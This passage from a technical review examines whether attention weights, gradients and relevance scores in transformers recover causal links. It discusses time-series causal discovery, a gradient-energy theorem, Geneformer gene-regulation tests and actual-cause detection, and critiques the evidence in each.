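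The shuffling test can't detect a hidden confounder either. In the example with H, a good network predicts Y from yesterday's X with an error variance of 1. Shuffling X raises the variance to 3, so the test would accept the false link by a wide margin.

Mahesh and colleagues use attention to handle causes whose delay varies. Their network takes the last 20 time steps and keeps the ten that receive the most attention. A second attention layer then relates the variables to each other. To find causal links, they hide one variable at a time from this second layer and compute the index above from the increase in error. They don't use the attention weights between variables alone as evidence.

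On 80 synthetic datasets with linear relations, the average AUC was between 0.70 and 0.78, compared with 0.47 to 0.67 for a standard Granger test. The F1 score was higher than the standard test's in three of the four groups of datasets, but lower with six variables (0.63 against 0.66). The standard test was at a serious disadvantage. Each dataset had 150 time steps, and the test used the same 20-step window. If it included all the variables, as the paper's definition does, then with ten variables it had to estimate 200 coefficients per series from 130 usable observations, so least squares had no unique solution.

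The index of Mahesh and colleagues also hides a variable from a trained network instead of fitting a second model without it, as Granger's comparison does. Suppose two thermometers record nearly the same temperature and a network predicts melting ice from their average. Hiding either thermometer disturbs the prediction, so both get a positive index. A model refitted without one thermometer would rely on the other, so the index would be close to zero. The index therefore measures influence in the model, and equals Granger causality only when the network uses its inputs as a refitted model would.

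### A theorem about gradients

The best theoretical case for reading causes from a transformer doesn't involve attention weights. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang assume that each variable depends on certain earlier values (its direct causes), on hidden processes and on noise. For a variable Y and an earlier value x, they define the gradient energy

H = E[ ( ∂ log p(Y | past) / ∂x )² ]

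Gradient energy measures how strongly the distribution of Y responds to a small change in one past value while the others stay the same. If Y is twice yesterday's X plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, the gradient energy is 4 for yesterday's X and 0 for every other past value.

The theorem states that H is positive exactly when x is a direct cause of Y. Apart from some smoothness conditions, it has four assumptions:

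- Conditional exogeneity. Once the direct causes of Y are known, the hidden processes that affect Y are independent of all the other past values. Some hidden variables are allowed, but not the one in the Granger example.
- No instantaneous effects. Every cause acts at least one time step before its effect.
- Lag coverage. The window of past values is long enough to include every direct cause.
- Faithfulness, in the sense of causal discovery.

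The proof is short. If x is not a direct cause of Y, the first three assumptions make Y independent of x given the rest of the past, so the distribution of Y doesn't change with x and H is zero. Conversely, if H is zero, Y is conditionally independent of x, and faithfulness rules out a direct link. The gradient energy is therefore zero in exactly the same cases as the conditional mutual information (CMI) between x and Y given the rest of the past. This means a derivative can be used to test conditional independence, and under the assumptions the result shows whether x is a direct cause of Y.

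This argument holds for any model that has learned the right conditional distribution, not just transformers. Wang, Wang and Huang found that a convolutional network did about as well as a deep transformer in many of their settings.

Their implementation is narrower than the theorem because they trained the networks to minimise squared error, so the networks learn the average of Y but not its spread. A variable that affects only the spread of Y has a positive H, but the gradient of the predicted average is zero, so the method would miss it. They also replaced plain gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the prediction back through the network and, in their version, multiplies each input by a modified gradient. They averaged the absolute scores over many samples and kept the highest-scoring candidates for each variable.

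### What the simulations show

The simulated systems had between 10 and 100 variables, with about three direct causes each. These are some of the F1 scores:

| System | Transformer with LRP | PCMCI | DYNOTEARS | VAR-LiNGAM | TCDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 variables | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Linear, 100 variables | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Nonlinear, 100 variables | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
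| Relations given by a neural network, noise added | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Relations given by a neural network, noise as an input | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Linear, ten successive graphs, a million observations | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

On linear data, the transformer only matched the best specialised methods, such as VAR-LiNGAM, which assumes linear relations with non-Gaussian noise. The transformer had a clear advantage on data with many variables and nonlinear relations. When the graph changed during the series, accuracy fell from 0.79 with two successive graphs to 0.25 with ten, even with a million observations.

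The comparison with PCMCI is less informative than it looks. With 100 variables and five time lags, there are 50,000 possible links, so a test with a 5% significance level and no correction for multiple tests would produce about 2,500 false links. PCMCI found every true link and made 2,500 errors on average, so its low score comes from how many links it kept. The transformer kept a fixed number per variable, which was close to the true number. PCMCI also used partial correlations, which are unsuited to nonlinear data. A fairer comparison would have kept only PCMCI's strongest few links per variable.

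The same fixed number distorts the test of hidden variables. As hidden variables increased from zero to ten, the transformer's F1 score fell from 0.95 to 0.60, and Wang, Wang and Huang conclude that hidden variables cause it to learn spurious links. But recall stayed at 1.00, and the reported errors are consistent with a method that always keeps three candidates for each of ten variables, or 30 links. With ten hidden variables, a precision of 0.44 implies that only about 13 of those links were real. Even a perfect ranking would have included about 17 false links, because there were no more true links to find.

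Hidden confounders are a problem in theory, as the Granger example shows, but we can't tell from this experiment how badly they affect the method. Wang, Wang and Huang improved the result by passing the graph to an algorithm that allows for hidden variables, but that algorithm may have helped just by deleting surplus links.

The method also did fairly well on air quality, traffic and medical data, with AUCs of 0.87, 0.70 and 0.72. The transformer had a single layer, a single head and a penalty that favoured sparse gradients, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary deep transformers. Using the same way of extracting links, a simple two-layer network without attention scored 0.91, 0.63 and 0.87.

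### Attention compared with relevance

Wang, Wang and Huang reject raw attention as a measure of causes, mainly because deep layers mix information from different tokens, an objection also raised in the debate about explanations. They still read graphs from attention to compare them with graphs from LRP. Attention revealed much more of the learned structure in one-layer transformers than in four-layer ones, and it also agreed better with LRP in the one-layer models.

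For example, suppose that A affects B one day later and B affects C the day after that. In a one-layer model, the attention weight from C to yesterday's B is a weight on the measurement of B. In a two-layer model, the vector at B may already contain information from A by the second layer, and the position that predicts C may already hold information about B from the first. The second layer can then attend to almost any position that holds a copy of the information needed to predict C.

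But greater depth improved the predictions. On nonlinear systems and long delays, LRP recovered the graph more accurately from deeper transformers. Someone who wants to use attention therefore has to choose a shallower model, which learned less of the structure in these difficult cases.

### Gene regulation

Single-cell foundation models such as Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on the gene activity of millions of individual cells, with genes as tokens. Some researchers have taken attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) compared attention scores with experiments in which biologists had switched genes off.

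The main dataset has more than 640,000 cells from the human cell line K562, with 2,024 genes silenced one at a time. For each silenced gene, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by their attention scores in layer 13 of Geneformer, which he had chosen beforehand using brain tissue. The AUROC is the probability that a gene whose activity changed ranks above one whose activity did not.

He compared attention with ordinary correlation and with three properties of each gene that can be calculated without a model: average activity, variance, and dropout rate (how often its measurement is zero). A second cell line, RPE1, comes from the retina.

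| Ranking | AUROC, K562 | AUROC, RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the gene's activity | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| All three gene properties together | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention to these | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

A ranking by variance is the same whichever gene the experimenters silence, so it contains no information about which genes regulate which. Yet it predicted the effects of silencing much better than attention did. Some genes seem to respond to almost any disturbance, and a score can do well just by ranking those genes first. An AUROC of 0.70 is therefore not evidence of regulation unless the analysis accounts for them. When Kendiukhov accounted for them, attention did not improve the predictions in either cell line.

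Attention clearly did better than correlation in RPE1, which is evidence against simply equating the two. In another K562 experiment, which increased gene activity instead of reducing it, attention did worse than correlation (0.55 against 0.65). Kendiukhov attributes the advantage in RPE1 to attention being a better proxy for the gene properties, and the last row of the table supports this explanation.

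His conclusion that attention captures co-expression, the tendency of two genes to be active together, is harder to support from these results. Equal AUROC values in K562 don't show that attention and correlation rank the same genes highly. When he removed what the gene properties could predict, attention's match with TRRUST, a database of known regulation, fell from 0.66 to 0.54, while correlation's fell only from 0.63 to 0.62. This suggests that attention mostly reflected the properties of single genes, whereas co-expression is a relation between two. The paper is inconsistent on this point, since it reports elsewhere that 97% of the TRRUST signal survives an adjustment for expression.

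Attention did contain some biological information, matching known protein interactions in early layers (AUROC 0.64) and known gene regulation in layer 15 (0.75). But a model can encode relations from a database without those relations improving predictions of what happens when a gene is silenced. Many genes that change are also indirect targets, several steps away from the silenced gene, so this test would undervalue a score that identified only direct links. Kendiukhov acknowledges that he had no positive control, a method known to recover true regulation, to show that the test can detect it.

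### What the gene ablations measured

Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention matched TRRUST, then zeroed the top 5, 10, 20 or 50. The AUROC stayed between 0.701 and 0.704, with no significant change. Zeroing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but significant drop. He concludes that the "regulatory" heads are less causally important than random ones.

But the AUROC here scores the attention weights, not Geneformer's predictions. Its starting value of 0.704 is the value for layer 13, so Kendiukhov presumably read the weights from that layer. Zeroing all the heads in layer 14 left the score at exactly 0.704, and so did switching off the feed-forward networks in layers 13 to 15. If the weights come from layer 13, neither change could have affected the score, because the network computes that layer's attention before any of those parts.

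However, zeroing the top TRRUST heads changed Geneformer's output scores 23 times as much as zeroing the same number of random heads. Kendiukhov uses this figure to show that the ablation worked, but it also means that these heads influenced the model's output more than random heads did. The experiment therefore shows only that the attention scores hardly depend on these heads. The comparison with gene properties is much better evidence against reading attention as regulation, and it doesn't rely on the ablations.

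### Causes of single events

A causal graph describes what can affect what in general, but people often want to know what caused a particular event. In the game Breakout, the paddle can affect the ball, but in most frames the paddle is nowhere near the ball. Philosophers call the causes of a particular event its actual causes. Attention looks suited to finding them because a network computes new attention weights for every input, whereas the causal graph stays the same.

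Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, tested this on simulations in which they knew the true causes. In most, a hidden rule determined from the current values whether one variable affected another at that moment. They also used a small version of Breakout and a robot that pushes a block past obstacles, where the simulator records which objects interact.

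For the attention method, they trained a multi-head attention model to predict the outcome and encouraged each head to focus on a single input. An input counted as a cause if its attention, averaged over the heads, exceeded a threshold. They chose the best threshold for each method and each simulation. The other methods were gradients, random replacement of inputs, and their own algorithm, JACI, which learns to predict the outcome from as few inputs as possible in each situation. These are the errors in per cent:

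| Simulation | Attention | Gradient | Random replacement | JACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One possible cause | 48 | 8.8 | 42 | 3.6 |
| Three possible causes | 47 | 41 | 44 | 4.5 |
| Chain of two causes | 46 | 46 | 47 | 9.3 |
| One cause, rarely active | 9.9 | 2.1 | 7.7 | 0.2 |
| Pushing a block | 39 | 22 | 41 | 13 |
| Breakout | 16 | 10 | 35 | 3.6 |

If the threshold can be set freely, a method can always answer "yes" or always answer "no", and one of these is wrong at most half the time. Errors of 46 to 48% are therefore close to what a method with no information would get. The 9.9% error for the rarely active cause isn't a success either, because that cause was active less than 10% of the time and a method that never reported a cause would have done about as well.

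Random replacement did almost as badly as attention, although it intervenes on the model's inputs. It tests whether other values of a variable could have changed the outcome, so a distant obstacle counts as a cause if it could have been in the way. Chuck and colleagues want to exclude such causes. The errors therefore partly reflect their strict definition, which puts any method designed for a looser one at a disadvantage. The attention method also averaged its heads equally, and such averages are often poor even at predicting how deleting an input affects a language model.

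### Matching a causal claim to its evidence

These studies use "causal" for claims that need different kinds of evidence. Good predictions support claims about dependence in the data, and altering a network supports claims about that network. A claim about causes in the world requires an intervention in the world or assumptions strong enough to replace one. A claim about what caused a single event also requires showing what would have happened without that cause.

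By this standard, the "causal verification" of Liu and colleagues tests influence in the model, because they shuffle the network's input without changing the system that produced the data. Their comparison with known graphs is separate and much stronger evidence about causes in the world. Similarly, when Rohekar and colleagues remove heads from an Othello model, they can show what the model uses to choose moves, but not whether a recovered graph follows the rules of the game.

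Wang, Wang and Huang describe interventions as the gold standard for causal relationships, but they intervened only on the inputs to their network. They shifted each input by one standard deviation, and the effects on the prediction correlated strongly with the LRP scores. This confirms that LRP describes the network well. If the network had learned the false link from X to Y in the Granger example, shifting X would still have changed its prediction of Y. Their claim about the world therefore rests on the four assumptions and on the match with the simulated graphs.

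Kendiukhov reports both kinds of evidence in one paper. Zeroing a head intervenes on Geneformer, while silencing a gene intervenes on a cell, and only the second can show that one gene affects another. Even that result is an average over many cells, so it doesn't establish why a gene was inactive in one particular cell. Chuck and colleagues could answer that kind of question only because they had written the rules or could consult the simulator.

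The simulated time series would allow a more direct test of attention with little effort. A researcher could set one variable to a new value inside the simulator, rather than in the network's input, and check whether the variables that respond at the next time step are the ones whose predictions attended to it.
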